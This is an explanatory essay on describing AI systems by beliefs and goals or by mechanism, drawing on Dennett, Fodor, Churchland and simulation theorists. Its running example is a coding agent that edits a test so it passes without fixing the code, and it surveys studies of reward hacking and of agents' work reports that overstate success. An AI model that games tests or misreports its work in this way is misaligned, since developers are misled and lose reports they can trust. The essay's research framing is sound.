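# Describing AI systems by beliefs and goals or by mechanism

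## Two ways to describe what an AI system does

People describe AI systems in two ways. An intentional description explains a system's behaviour by its beliefs, desires, goals and intentions, for example that the chatbot thinks the user is a student or that the agent is trying to finish the job. (In philosophy, "intentional" in this sense means "about something", not "on purpose".) A mechanistic description explains the same behaviour by the system's training, algorithm, internal activity or chips, without referring to beliefs or desires. Philosophers were debating the two kinds of description long before chatbots existed, often using the chess computer as an example. Engineers, journalists and ordinary users now switch between them all the time, often within a sentence.

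Suppose a programmer has a function that adds up an invoice. It returns 90 when it should return 100, so a test that checks for 100 fails. The programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that can read files, edit them and run commands, to make the failing test pass. The agent opens the test file, changes 100 to 90 without fixing the function, runs the test again and reports that it passes.

The invoice example is made up, but real coding agents do behave this way. *Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) lists modifying or deleting tests among the known ways coding agents earn credit without doing the work. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, reviewed runs of one of its own models and found test tampering in 3.69% of them.

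AI agents now do a good deal of work unsupervised. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents finished, without human intervention, 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. As of mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays in its research organization for every human workday. People can't read that much activity line by line, so they rely on short descriptions of it, and the wording affects what they expect the agent to do next.

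### The edit as belief and desire

In the intentional description, the agent changed the number in the test file because it wanted the test to pass and believed that the change would make it pass.

Anyone can follow a description in terms of beliefs and goals, because people explain and predict one another's behaviour that way. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. Its basic units are propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case. For example, a programmer can hope that the test passes, a colleague can doubt that it will, and an agent, described this way, can want it to. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this shared practice is why people can convey so much to one another in very short messages.

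The description is only three sentences long, but it supports many predictions. If the programmer makes the test file read-only and repeats the request, an agent that wants the test to pass will look for another way, perhaps by rewriting the function to return 100 whatever the invoice holds, or by telling the test runner to skip the test. If the programmer mentions that a colleague will run a clean copy of the tests afterwards, an agent that wants to pass that check too has a reason to repair the function. A reader can make these predictions without knowing anything about how the agent is built.

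A single edit to the test isn't enough to show which desire the system had. The edit fits "it wanted the test to pass", "it wanted to do as it was told, and took the request literally", and "it believed the test was wrong and wanted to correct it". Adding "and don't touch the tests" to the request would help distinguish these explanations, since a literal-minded agent would comply, while one that wants the test to pass no matter what might still edit the tests.

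The description also leaves out where the behaviour came from and what an engineer would have to change to stop it. Nor does saying that a model wants a test to pass help anyone predict the odd ways in which these systems fail. For example, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites evidence that superficial changes to a task's phrasing can make a model's performance collapse.

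### What is inside a coding agent

A mechanistic description needs some parts to refer to. Gui splits a coding agent into a language model and a harness. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and returns text, and it "never acts on its own". The harness is ordinary program code around the model, and it runs a loop:

1. It opens a history that contains only the task, and sends this to the model together with a list of tools (read a file, edit a file, run a command).
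2. The model returns a response, which the harness adds to the history.
3. If the response contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends the longer history back to the model.
4. If the response contains no such request, the loop stops and the response goes to the user as the final answer.

In the invoice case, the model produced text requesting an edit to the test file, and the harness made the edit. The agent is the model and the harness working together, in Gui's definition, "across multiple steps toward a goal", so even the technical definition of an agent refers to a goal.

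The model itself works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In an example from Millière and Buckner, the model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". To produce a longer text, the system repeatedly picks a probable token, adds it to the end and runs the model on the lengthened text.

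The network that computes these probabilities consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The units' outputs, called activations, vary with the input. In the transformer, the dominant design, every token starts as a list of numbers, and at each layer a step called attention mixes in information from other tokens according to how relevant they are. This lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

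Engineers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they run the network on an enormous amount of text and code, measure how badly it predicts each next token, and use an optimization algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the error. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions poorly, so engineers train it further on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked. Coding models also go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic check gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more probable. For coding tasks the check is usually a set of tests, which makes this stage relevant to the invoice case.

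### The same edit, by mechanism

A description at the level of training might be that reinforcement learning rewarded attempts that ended with passing tests. Some attempts passed because the model had edited the tests, and the algorithm made these more probable along with the honest ones. Gui explains that the reward only partly specifies what the engineers want, so training reinforces a trick that satisfies the reward just as it would reinforce a real solution. Gui uses the term "learned shortcut" for a related trick, retrieving the finished fix from a project's stored history. The Qwen Team adds that such tests score only the final state of the files, so they can't detect how the agent produced it.

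This description lets a reader predict that other models with a similar reward will do similar things. It also identifies something to change, which "it wanted the test to pass" does not. The Qwen Team screened out tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match their tests, and monitored whole runs as well as outcomes. Across three variants of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the share of tasks that the model "solved" through shortcuts of any kind fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

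An explanation based on training is still a hypothesis and can be wrong in a particular case, so the claim that a model learned to tamper with tests because tampering was rewarded needs to be checked against the training record. In the Qwen Team's data, runs with test tampering succeeded 47.29% of the time, against 59.99% for the model's runs overall, in an environment where the team had already closed off several shortcuts. The model may tamper mostly on tasks it was going to fail anyway, which a comparison of averages can't rule out. The history of training also doesn't explain why the agent edited this test on this occasion, when on other occasions it repairs the function.

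A mechanistic description covers what the network computes. The task, the error message and the test file produced a pattern of activations that made the tokens that begin an edit to the test more probable than those that begin an edit to the function. A full account would identify the circuit, the part of the network that is causally responsible. Millière and Buckner describe work of this kind on grammar, in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. An equally good account of the test edit would let an engineer predict which wordings of the request trigger it, including wordings that wouldn't change what a sensible person would do. It might also let the engineer prevent the edit by changing the network's activations. But matching a verb to its subject is a much smaller task than a coding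 job that runs for hours, and a list of activations leaves out what most readers care about, which is that the invoice is still wrong and the programmer thinks it is right.

People often confuse what a model was trained to do with what it computes. "It only predicts the next token" is roughly true of the pretraining objective, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is a complete description of what the trained network does. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy.

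At the level of hardware, chips performed a very long series of multiplications and additions on stored numbers and ended in an electrical state that encodes the edit. In principle, everything the agent does follows from this description, including what happens if a memory fault corrupts the output, which no account of the agent's training or goals would cover. In practice, the description is good for predicting speed, power use and breakdowns, but it has no terms for tokens or tests.

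### Dennett's three stances

In the 1970s the American philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted descriptions like these by what a person has to assume to use them to make predictions. His usual example was the chess computer. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) quotes the main passage at length.

From the physical stance, a person predicts a chess computer's move from the machine's actual state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of a typed-in move through the circuits until a reply comes out. Dennett thought this "a pointless and herculean labor", though one that would work in principle. From the design stance, a person predicts the move from the program's design, assuming nothing breaks. If the program contains a table of replies to standard openings, the person can look up its next move there without examining the circuits. From the intentional stance, a person also assumes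 that the design is rational, and works out what a good move would be given the information the computer has. If the computer's queen is under attack and a safe square is free, the person would expect it to move the queen.

In Dennett's intentional stance, an observer credits a system with the beliefs it ought to have, given its history and what it can perceive, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and then expects it to do whatever would be rational. The method is attractive because it works regardless of what is inside the system. Dennett imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both act like a woman named Mary. Ruth's inner processes closely model Mary's, while Sally runs on a quite different program. Mary's beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three equally well. Only things like response delays and errors might reveal Sally's difference, and the intentional stance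 doesn't help predict those. This is a real limitation for anyone whose job is finding an AI system's errors.

The coding agent fits this scheme less neatly than the chess computer. Engineers designed its harness and training procedure, but nobody wrote the computation that selects the test file; training produced it. Someone who takes the design stance and reasons from what the builders intended will expect the agent to repair the function, and will probably predict its behaviour less accurately than someone who reasons from what training rewarded.

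The desire is also hard to choose. In chess, winning is the point of the game, so an observer knows what the computer "wants" before it moves. By Dennett's recipe, a coding agent ought to want a working function, but that gives the wrong prediction. After seeing the edit, an observer can attribute a desire for a passing test instead, but that desire hasn't predicted anything until it gets the next case right.

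### Useful, real, conscious

People who argue over whether the agent "really wanted" the test to pass are often asking different questions. One person may be asking which words are useful for predicting, explaining or correcting the agent. Another may be asking whether the agent actually has a desire or only behaves as if it had one. A third may be asking whether the agent is conscious and feels anything when the test fails.

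Dennett wrote that the success of the intentional stance is "settled pragmatically, without reference to whether the object *really* has beliefs", so a chess computer can qualify as an intentional system whether or not any computer can think or be conscious. On Stich's reading, Dennett considered the attributed beliefs and desires "idealized fictions" that help in calculating what a system will do, though Dennett's later writing treats them as real patterns in behaviour. Other philosophers hold that a system has a desire only if some state inside it carries the content of that desire and helps to cause what the system does.

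Whether a desire requires a matching internal state matters in the invoice case. Suppose "it wanted the test to pass" predicts the agent well for a month, and then engineers examine the network and find no state that represents the test passing. If real desires require such a state, the sentence was false, though useful. But if having a desire just means being predictable in this way, the sentence was true, and what the engineers found doesn't count against it.

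Saying that an agent has a goal, in either vocabulary, does not imply that it feels anything. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about agency, which they say a system could have in some limited form without being conscious. The discussion below covers whether words like "belief" and "goal" are useful and whether the states they describe are real, and it leaves aside whether AI systems are conscious.

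## Fodor's argument that everyday psychology makes short messages enough

One reason to describe a coding agent by its beliefs and goals is that people find it very useful to describe one another that way, and can do so in few words. Fodor made the best-known case for this in the first chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), where he defended folk psychology, which he called commonsense psychology, against philosophers who expected science to do away with it. In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a review of the book, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) quote his view that its collapse would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

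### A phone call from Arizona

A stranger phones Fodor at his office in New York from, say, Arizona, and asks whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor thanks him and says he will be at the stranger's airport on the 3 p.m. flight. They say nothing else, but days later and several thousand miles away, Fodor gets off the plane and the stranger is there to meet him. Neither mentioned buying a ticket, packing a bag or driving to the airport. Fodor's explanation is that they used folk psychology to predict each other's behavior, "bridging the gap between utterances and actions".

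The caller uses two generalisations to predict the speaker's arrival from what the speaker says. Someone who says "I'll be at your airport on the 3 p.m. flight" intends, other things being equal, to be there. Someone who intends to be there will, other things being equal, do what it takes to get there.

Fodor makes three claims for the theory that contains these generalisations. The first is that it usually works. People notice its failures because they are dramatic, and overlook its successes because they happen constantly. It works on complete strangers, and outside the laboratory. Mechanics is the best science of middle-sized objects, but it can't be used to predict where Fodor's body will be next Thursday. The way to find out is to ask him. Fodor gives no success rate. He says that nobody could quantify one, but his impression is that people manage pretty well.

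He also claims that the theory is deep, meaning that it explains behaviour by causes nobody can observe and reaches its predictions by combining several generalisations. His example is Hermia in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who finds herself alone in a wood and concludes that Demetrius has murdered her lover, Lysander. She can't be relying on a rule that rivals kill each other, because they mostly don't. She reasons that Lysander loves her and so wouldn't have left her there willingly, that Demetrius is his rival, and that Demetrius believes a living Lysander stands in his way. She then needs a principle that links wants and beliefs to action:

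If x wants P, and x believes that P won't happen unless Q, and x believes that x can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, x tries to bring about Q.

P and Q can stand for anything, so the same principle covers both murders and lecture trips. Weather lore like "red sky at night" has no such structure, and Fodor was not surprised that it works badly.

Fodor's last claim is that only everyday psychology lets people state the connection between what he says on the phone and what he does on the day. A description of his bodily movements would miss this connection, since different movements would count as turning up if he came by another route. Similarly, a burnt child avoids the fire, but which movement counts as avoiding it depends on where the child and the fire are. Even "word", he argued, is a psychological category, because no acoustic property is common to all utterances of a given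 word. He thought this was why nobody could build a typewriter that takes dictation. Machines now do take dictation, so the example is out of date, but they usually learn from recordings that people have transcribed and so rely on the human category. Fodor added that even if a finished physics could replace folk psychology in principle, that would be no reason to drop it, just as nobody gives up geology because rivers are physical objects.

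### The argument in premises

"Compression" is a gloss on Fodor's argument; his own phrase is the one about bridging a gap. The gloss fits, though. A compressed file can be short because the program that opens it already has the rules for expanding it, and the phone call can be short because the person at the other end has them too. As numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. The two messages state very little of what the two people go on to do.
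2. Each person can still predict, usually correctly, what the other will do.
3. So each fills in the rest from something he already has.
4. What he has is a theory, whose generalisations lead from words to intentions and, through beliefs and desires, from intentions to actions.
5. Speaker and hearer already share this theory, and each relies on the other's having it.
6. The theory is accurate enough about both of them that what it fills in usually comes true.
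7. Therefore a short message is enough for them to coordinate, because the shared theory supplies what the message leaves out.

Premise 1 needs no defence. No statistics support premise 2, but even Paul Churchland, the best-known critic of everyday psychology, grants in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) that people predict one another with remarkable success.

Premise 3 is right, but Fodor gives psychology too much credit. The caller also has to know which airport is "his", that airlines keep to timetables, and that hosts collect their visiting speakers, none of which is about anyone's beliefs or desires. If Fodor and the caller shared the same folk psychology but had different customs about guests, Fodor might find no one waiting for him at the airport.

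Premise 5 requires more than it seems to. Fodor has to expect the caller to apply the theory, or he wouldn't stop after one sentence. But two parties can share a theory without having the same kind of mind. Churchland imagines a Martian whose own psychology is very different from ours, but who could still correctly attribute beliefs and desires to people by applying the principles of folk psychology to their behaviour. So a speaker might be able to apply the theory to others even though it is false of the speaker. This possibility matters when one of the speakers is an AI system, though it hardly matters when both are human.

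That leaves premises 4 and 6, which philosophers have attacked directly.

### Exceptions and the meandering river

People who say they will be on the 3 p.m. flight don't always intend to be. The speaker may be lying, giving an example of a false sentence, or talking in his sleep, or he may speak only Urdu and have produced the English words by accident. Defenders of the generalisation that people intend what they say they intend therefore add a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause. Critics reply that the generalisation is false without this clause and empty with it, because no event could count against "people intend what they say they intend, unless they don't".

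Fodor answers with an example from geology. A meandering river erodes its outside bank unless the river freezes or dries up, or somebody lines the bank with concrete. Nobody thinks these exceptions make the generalisation empty, because it describes what happens wherever geology's idealisations hold. Fodor admitted that it is "a long story" how a generalisation can be both hedged and informative, but whatever explanation works for geology would also work for folk psychology.

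The philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that folk psychology still differs from real sciences, which can in principle replace the rider with a full list of exceptions. Fodor replied that only basic physics meets this standard. A geologist can't complete the list in geological terms, because some exceptions, such as somebody building a dam, aren't geological events. Exceptions are explained in some other vocabulary, usually that of a lower-level science. For example, a current fails to flow because the terminals have oxidised, or a man no longer recognises familiar objects because his brain is damaged. This fits a view Fodor had held since the 1970s. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains, he thought that every event a higher-level science covers is also a physical event, but that the higher-level laws don't reduce to physical ones, partly because physically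 different things can share a higher-level property.

Churchland doesn't treat the qualifying clause as the problem either. He states several laws of folk psychology with phrases like "barring confusion, distraction, etc.", and compares them to the gas law, which needs "barring very high pressure or density".

The river example shows that some hedged generalisations are informative, but not that all of them are. A reasonable test is whether anyone can find evidence, apart from the failed prediction, that other things were not equal. A geologist can inspect the concrete. If Fodor doesn't arrive, his host can ring the airline and learn that it cancelled the flight. If Fodor's absence were the only evidence that something had interfered, the critics would be right about that use of "other things being equal".

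### Churchland's case that the theory is false

Churchland agrees with Fodor that folk psychology is a theory. He points out that "if x fears that p, then x desires that not-p" has the same form as a law of physics, except that it has propositions where the law has numbers. Because folk psychology is a theory, it could be false, and he thinks it probably is.

He gives three grounds. First, folk psychology explains almost nothing about mental illness, creative imagination, sleep, memory, how a fielder catches a fly ball on the run, or how infants learn before they have language. Second, it has made almost no progress in about 2,500 years, so people today explain one another hardly better than Sophocles did. Its scope has also shrunk, since people once used it to explain storms by the sea's fury and the wind's anger. Third, its categories show no sign of fitting into neuroscience.

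Fodor and others defended beliefs and desires as functional states, defined by how they interact with one another and with behaviour, whatever they are made of. Churchland replies with a parable about alchemy, which explained the properties of metals by spirits such as "mercury" and "sulphur". An alchemist under pressure from the new chemistry could have declared that being "ensouled by mercury" was really a functional state, defined by shininess, melting under heat and so on. This defence would have sounded sensible while protecting a terrible theory. Churchland claims only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, meaning outright replacement by a better theory, and not that he has shown it to be false.

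Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, address each of the three grounds. They see no reason why a theory of ordinary human action should also explain sleep or ball-catching, and they recall that early optics suffered because people demanded that it explain facts that belonged to the physiology and psychology of vision. They doubt that folk psychology has stood still, since people now appeal more readily to circumstances and unconscious motives than they did two centuries ago. In any case, its ordinary users, like detectives, apply generalisations and aren't trying to discover new ones. People have judged for thousands of years that a rock broke a pot, and the age of that kind of judgement is no reason to doubt it.

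They concede that beliefs and desires probably won't translate neatly into brain states, but deny that this makes them unreal. Churchland's argument omits a position Davidson had described, in which each particular belief is a particular event in the brain, although no law links kinds of belief with kinds of brain event. On that view, beliefs can exist and cause what people do even if psychology does not reduce to neuroscience.

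Horgan and Woodward make the stronger case on the first two grounds. The third is harder to settle, since showing that Davidson's position is possible doesn't show that it is true. But the compression argument doesn't depend on the outcome, because premise 6 requires only that the theory predict well in the domain it covers, and a false theory can do that. For example, Churchland lists the turning sphere of the heavens among the errors common sense has given up, but navigators can still steer by the stars as if the sphere were there.

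Fodor wanted belief-desire explanations to be literally true, not just useful for prediction. On his account, this requires inner states that have content and cause behaviour. According to Jones and colleagues, he thought science was relevant because people use beliefs and desires in causal explanations, which are false if nothing inside the person corresponds to those beliefs and desires. Comfortable chairs and Picasso prints, by contrast, exist even though no respectable science mentions them.

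Horgan and Woodward give too little attention to the examples of storms and the angry sea. For most of history people confidently applied folk psychology to things it doesn't fit, so its success with human beings is weak evidence that it will succeed with anything else.

### Whether there is a gap to bridge

In *Commonsense Psychology*, a doctoral dissertation on Fodor and his critics, Gall (2014) disputes premises 3 and 4. She finds it odd to suggest that anything needs explaining when a restaurant customer asks for coffee and somebody brings it. She imagines Fodor insisting that the customer must have consulted a generalisation that servers very often bring what people ask for. Gall takes her method from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that many philosophical problems dissolve once one looks carefully at how people use words. In her view, talk of beliefs and wants is an everyday practice,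 not a primitive science. She notices that philosophers define folk psychology sometimes as a body of knowledge and sometimes as a skill, though a person can have a skill without the matching knowledge, as when a pitcher can throw a curveball but can't say how.

She is right that nobody in the restaurant makes an inference they could report, and that smooth coordination doesn't prove people are using a theory. A trained skill might produce the same result, and so might imagining oneself in the other person's position, which is how simulation theory says people do it. Her example is less convincing when the coffee doesn't come. The customer then wonders whether the waiter misheard, forgot, or found the machine broken. Each guess suggests a different thing to do next, and something has to produce these guesses.

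So premise 4 should probably be only that people share some way of getting from words to actions, which may or may not be a theory. This weaker premise still supports the conclusion about short messages between people, but it makes the argument harder to extend beyond people. A skill that people have practised only on one another may work only on people, whereas a theory can be true of anything that fits it, including Martians.

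### "All tests pass"

Suppose a coding agent finishes a job and writes "All tests pass." The message is shorter than Fodor's, and the developer who reads it infers that the agent ran the tests on the final version of the code, that the tests check what they should, and that the feature therefore works.

Fodor's argument applies to this case only if "people generally do what they say they will do" has a counterpart that is true of the agent. For a finished job, the counterpart is that the agent generally did what it reports having done, with the result it reports. The argument also requires that when this generalisation fails, something at a lower level explains the failure, such as the files, the harness, the training or the network's activations.

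Bennett argues in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* for a further condition, that a belief-desire account is legitimate only where no single mechanism explains the same behaviour. A thermostat fails this condition because its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, which leaves nothing for "it wants the room at 68" to explain. If a harness printed "All tests pass" whenever the test command ended without an error, the developer should treat the message as a gauge reading.

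Premise 5 holds for a language model trained on human writing, which can produce the sentence that a developer will take in the expected way, much as Churchland's Martian could. But premise 5 can hold when premise 6 does not, as in the invoice example. After the agent edited the test, its report that the test passed was true. The programmer's false belief that the function now works came entirely from what the programmer assumed beyond what the report said.

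Researchers have started to measure how closely agents' reports match the record. Much of their data comes from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents that had grown to 707 code repositories by September 2026. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from this collection with the logs of what the agents had done. They found that 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support. The scores they published for an automatic detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. Because a typical report contains several claims, a reader who accepts whole reports will often accept a claim that is false or unsupported.

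Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 13 misstated what the agent had done or when, while 235 overstated what its work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request it was supposed to update drew on a contributor's own copy, so the pull request was not updated. In another, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next try. The count includes only errors that someone caught, so errors that are hard for users to notice may be more common than it suggests.

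In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that across 5,851 sessions, a final report referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Leaving actions out isn't in itself a defect, since Fodor's sentence on the phone left out nearly everything too. When the researchers gave a language model the reports without the logs and asked it to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken, it recovered about a fifth of the log. But they had told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. A hearer does add such steps on Fodor's account, so the figure measures what the text contains, not what an experienced developer could infer from it.

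Their other result is more worrying. Agents often state a plan before they start. The further their work departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan relative to what they had actually done. A developer who read the plan and sees it repeated in the report will take this as confirmation that the agent followed it, but such confirmation is least reliable when the work departed furthest from the plan.

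Agents' errors about their own success also tend toward claiming it. AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in email, calendar, payment and similar apps, on which agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents declared success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs and admitted failure in the other 454. Because the figures cover only failed runs, they don't show how often a declaration of success is true. The count leaves out two agent designs that always wrote "success" on finishing, whatever had happened. Bennett's condition rules out those two, because one fixed habit explains why they write the word and a reader learns nothing from it.

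Agents' admissions of failure look much more reliable than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents. The record didn't support nine of their final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a test of four coding agents, two of which left tool calls that the author could read. Those two ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 of their steps. The agents edited test files most of the time, because the task called for new tests, but their edited tests never passed when the project's original tests failed. However, one message had the same flaw as the one about the invoice. An agent reported that its one test passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests.

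*Truthgate* (2026) reports a small pilot that is closer to the invoice case. A small language model worked on tasks it couldn't honestly complete because they included a contradictory test. In nine of the 12 runs with no rule against editing tests, the model edited the contradictory test and declared the job done. Its report disclosed the edit all nine times, so a developer who read past the word "done" would have known about it. The model never hid a failure across 36 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate of hidden failures could still be as high as 8%, and larger models may behave differently.

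Better models may improve coding agents' code faster than the accuracy of their reports. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against something the agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work. Over the period studied, pushback became less frequent overall, but the share of episodes involving inaccurate reports grew.

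Researchers can already explain some of the exceptions at a lower level, as Fodor's argument requires. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker with a command that kept only output lines containing "Checked". The one remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error. The faulty command, which is recorded in the log, explains the mistaken report. *Truthgate* offers an explanation based on the wording of the request. When the prompt put the tests off limits and told the agent to say so if they couldn't all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs. Without the second instruction, it declared the job done in four of 12 runs, though it disclosed the failure each time.

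Training may explain why the errors tend to overstate success. If confident claims of completion earn reward, training will reinforce them whether or not they are true. Yang and colleagues cite a model, trained to simulate agents' environments, that learned to add assurances of success to its output. This raised its scores from an automatic judge without making its predictions more accurate. The explanation remains a hypothesis for coding agents.

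Fodor's exceptions, such as cancelled flights and people talking in their sleep, are accidents that the theory doesn't cover, and they don't add up to a tendency. An error rate of one claim in five, with most of the caught errors in the agent's favour, does look like a tendency. If the outside bank silted up on one river bend in five, geologists would look for a better generalisation instead of continuing to say "other things being equal". For coding agents, the evidence so far suggests a narrower generalisation than "it did what it says it did". An agent's account of which actions it took is usually right, and its admissions of failure are very probably right, but its claim that the whole job is done needs checking. We don't know how human programmers would score, because the researchers compared agents' reports with logs and not with reports that people write.

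Checking a short message uses up some of the effort it saved. When users challenged a false or unsupported claim, sorting it out took them 4.3 more messages on average and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. Yang and colleagues' detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, while the same model caught 60% when given a one-line request to look for them. The detector needs the full log because "All tests pass" doesn't show which tests the agent ran or whether it rewrote one first.

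## Simulation theory and whether it extends to AI

Fodor assumed that people use a shared theory to get from a short message to a prediction. Since 1986, a rival group of philosophers has argued that people predict one another by using their own minds as a model. Which view is right hardly matters for two people on the phone, but it may matter a good deal when one of the parties is an AI system, because a model, unlike a theory, has to resemble the thing it models.

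### A textbook or a wind tunnel

The view Fodor took for granted is now called theory-theory. It holds that people attribute mental states by applying an implicit theory of how minds work, much as speakers follow rules of grammar they couldn't state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives a sample law that links wants and beliefs to action, much the same principle Fodor used to explain Hermia's reasoning. Some theory-theorists think children work out such laws by forming and revising hypotheses, as scientists do, while others think much of the theory is innate.

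According to simulation theory, people don't need most of these laws. A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move can imagine sitting on the other side of the board and decide what she would play. She doesn't need general knowledge about how chess players think, because she can use her own ability to play chess.

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, explain the difference with an aeroplane. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate it from the plane's specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics. Or she can build a scale model and test it in a wind tunnel. The second method needs a little theory, since she has to know which features to copy, but after that she only has to watch how the model behaves.

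Simulationists argue that their account is more economical. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* spells out the kind of law a theory-theorist needs to predict what someone will do after losing a credit card. The law has clauses for what the person believes will happen unless she acts, whether she wants to prevent it, and whether she expects the remedy to have some worse effect, and it ends in "etc." People work out what they would do about their own lost card by thinking about the card and deciding to ring the bank, without consulting such a law. If they can predict what other people will do in the same way, a second store of laws that mirrors this thinking looks redundant. But evolution doesn't always produce the economical design, so this argument can't settle the matter without experiments.

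### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher, gave the most detailed account of how a simulation runs. Suppose Frank is standing outside a café. He wants a beer and believes that the café sells it, and a friend wants to predict what he will do. On Goldman's account she goes through three stages:

1. She imagines wanting a beer and believing that the café sells it, and feeds these pretend states into her own decision-making system. The system is running "off-line", disconnected from whatever normally turns her decisions into movements, so it produces a decision to go in without making her walk anywhere.
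2. She notices this pretend decision in herself and recognises it as a decision to go in.
3. She attributes the decision to Frank.

Stich and Nichols, who reject simulation theory, say it works only if the friend's decision-making system is similar to Frank's and the beliefs and desires she feeds into it are close to his.

People can also run the same procedure backwards, from an action to its explanation. If a stranger in a restaurant addresses a diner in a foreign language, the diner can look for beliefs and desires that would have led him to do the same. Perhaps the stranger thinks the diner speaks only that language, or wants to impress him or make him laugh. Many combinations of beliefs and desires would produce the same behaviour. Evidence about the stranger rules out some of them, and according to Goldman, people choose from the rest whatever would be natural for themselves. This is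 a sensible way to explain another person's behaviour, but it is much riskier with a machine.

Robert Gordon, another American philosopher, thinks Goldman's second stage is unnecessary. He borrows an idea from Gareth Evans, who pointed out that people find out whether they believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield by asking themselves whether it is, not by looking inward. Gordon calls this an ascent routine, and he thinks it works inside a simulation too. Suppose Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. Someone who wants to know what else Tom believes imagines being Tom and asks whether Fido enjoys watching television. The answer is yes, so they conclude that Tom believes it. Gordon compares this to an actor who becomes the character. The predictor asks what Tom would do in his situation, which can differ from what the predictor would do in it.

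Jane Heal, a British philosopher, arrived at a similar view independently in 1986 and called it replication. She limits it to thinking in which one state leads to another because of what the two are about. For example, wanting sushi and believing that a certain restaurant delivers it leads someone to ring the restaurant. Imagination can't show a predictor how an unfamiliar drug is affecting someone's mood. The predictor has to know something about the drug, and so needs a theory.

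Dennett objected that all simulation is really a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what he imagines depends on how much physics he knows, and he saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people are much more like one another than like bridges. When the target is relevantly similar, the predictor can run her own thought processes and use the result as her prediction. Frank Jackson then argued that this brings a theory back in, since she must assume that the other person is like her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good answer to this. Salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, but dissolving doesn't involve any knowledge of chemistry. Similarly, a simulation can depend on a likeness that the person running it has never thought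 about, so she may not notice when the likeness is missing.

### Using the model without believing it

Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, offers a third option. He suggests that folk psychology makes no claims about the inside of the head, although philosophers usually ask what it claims and whether those claims are true. He compares it to the models biologists use to study natural selection. A biologist sets up an imaginary population with a few genotypes, fitness values and mating rules, and works out what would happen to it. Any statement about how a real population resembles the model is separate from the model itself.

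Godfrey-Smith uses the word "construal" for a view about how a model matches its target. One scientist may treat a model only as a way to get predictions, while another treats the same model as a map of the target's inner workings. People do something similar with beliefs and desires. A motorist who wonders whether the driver ahead wants to turn left only needs to know where the car will go. A court that asks whether the defendant feared for his life when he fired is asking about a state inside him. People also apply the same model to a neighbour, his dog and a political faction, usually with a different construal each time. Often they have no definite construal in mind, and Godfrey-Smith thinks that what they say then has no definite truth conditions.

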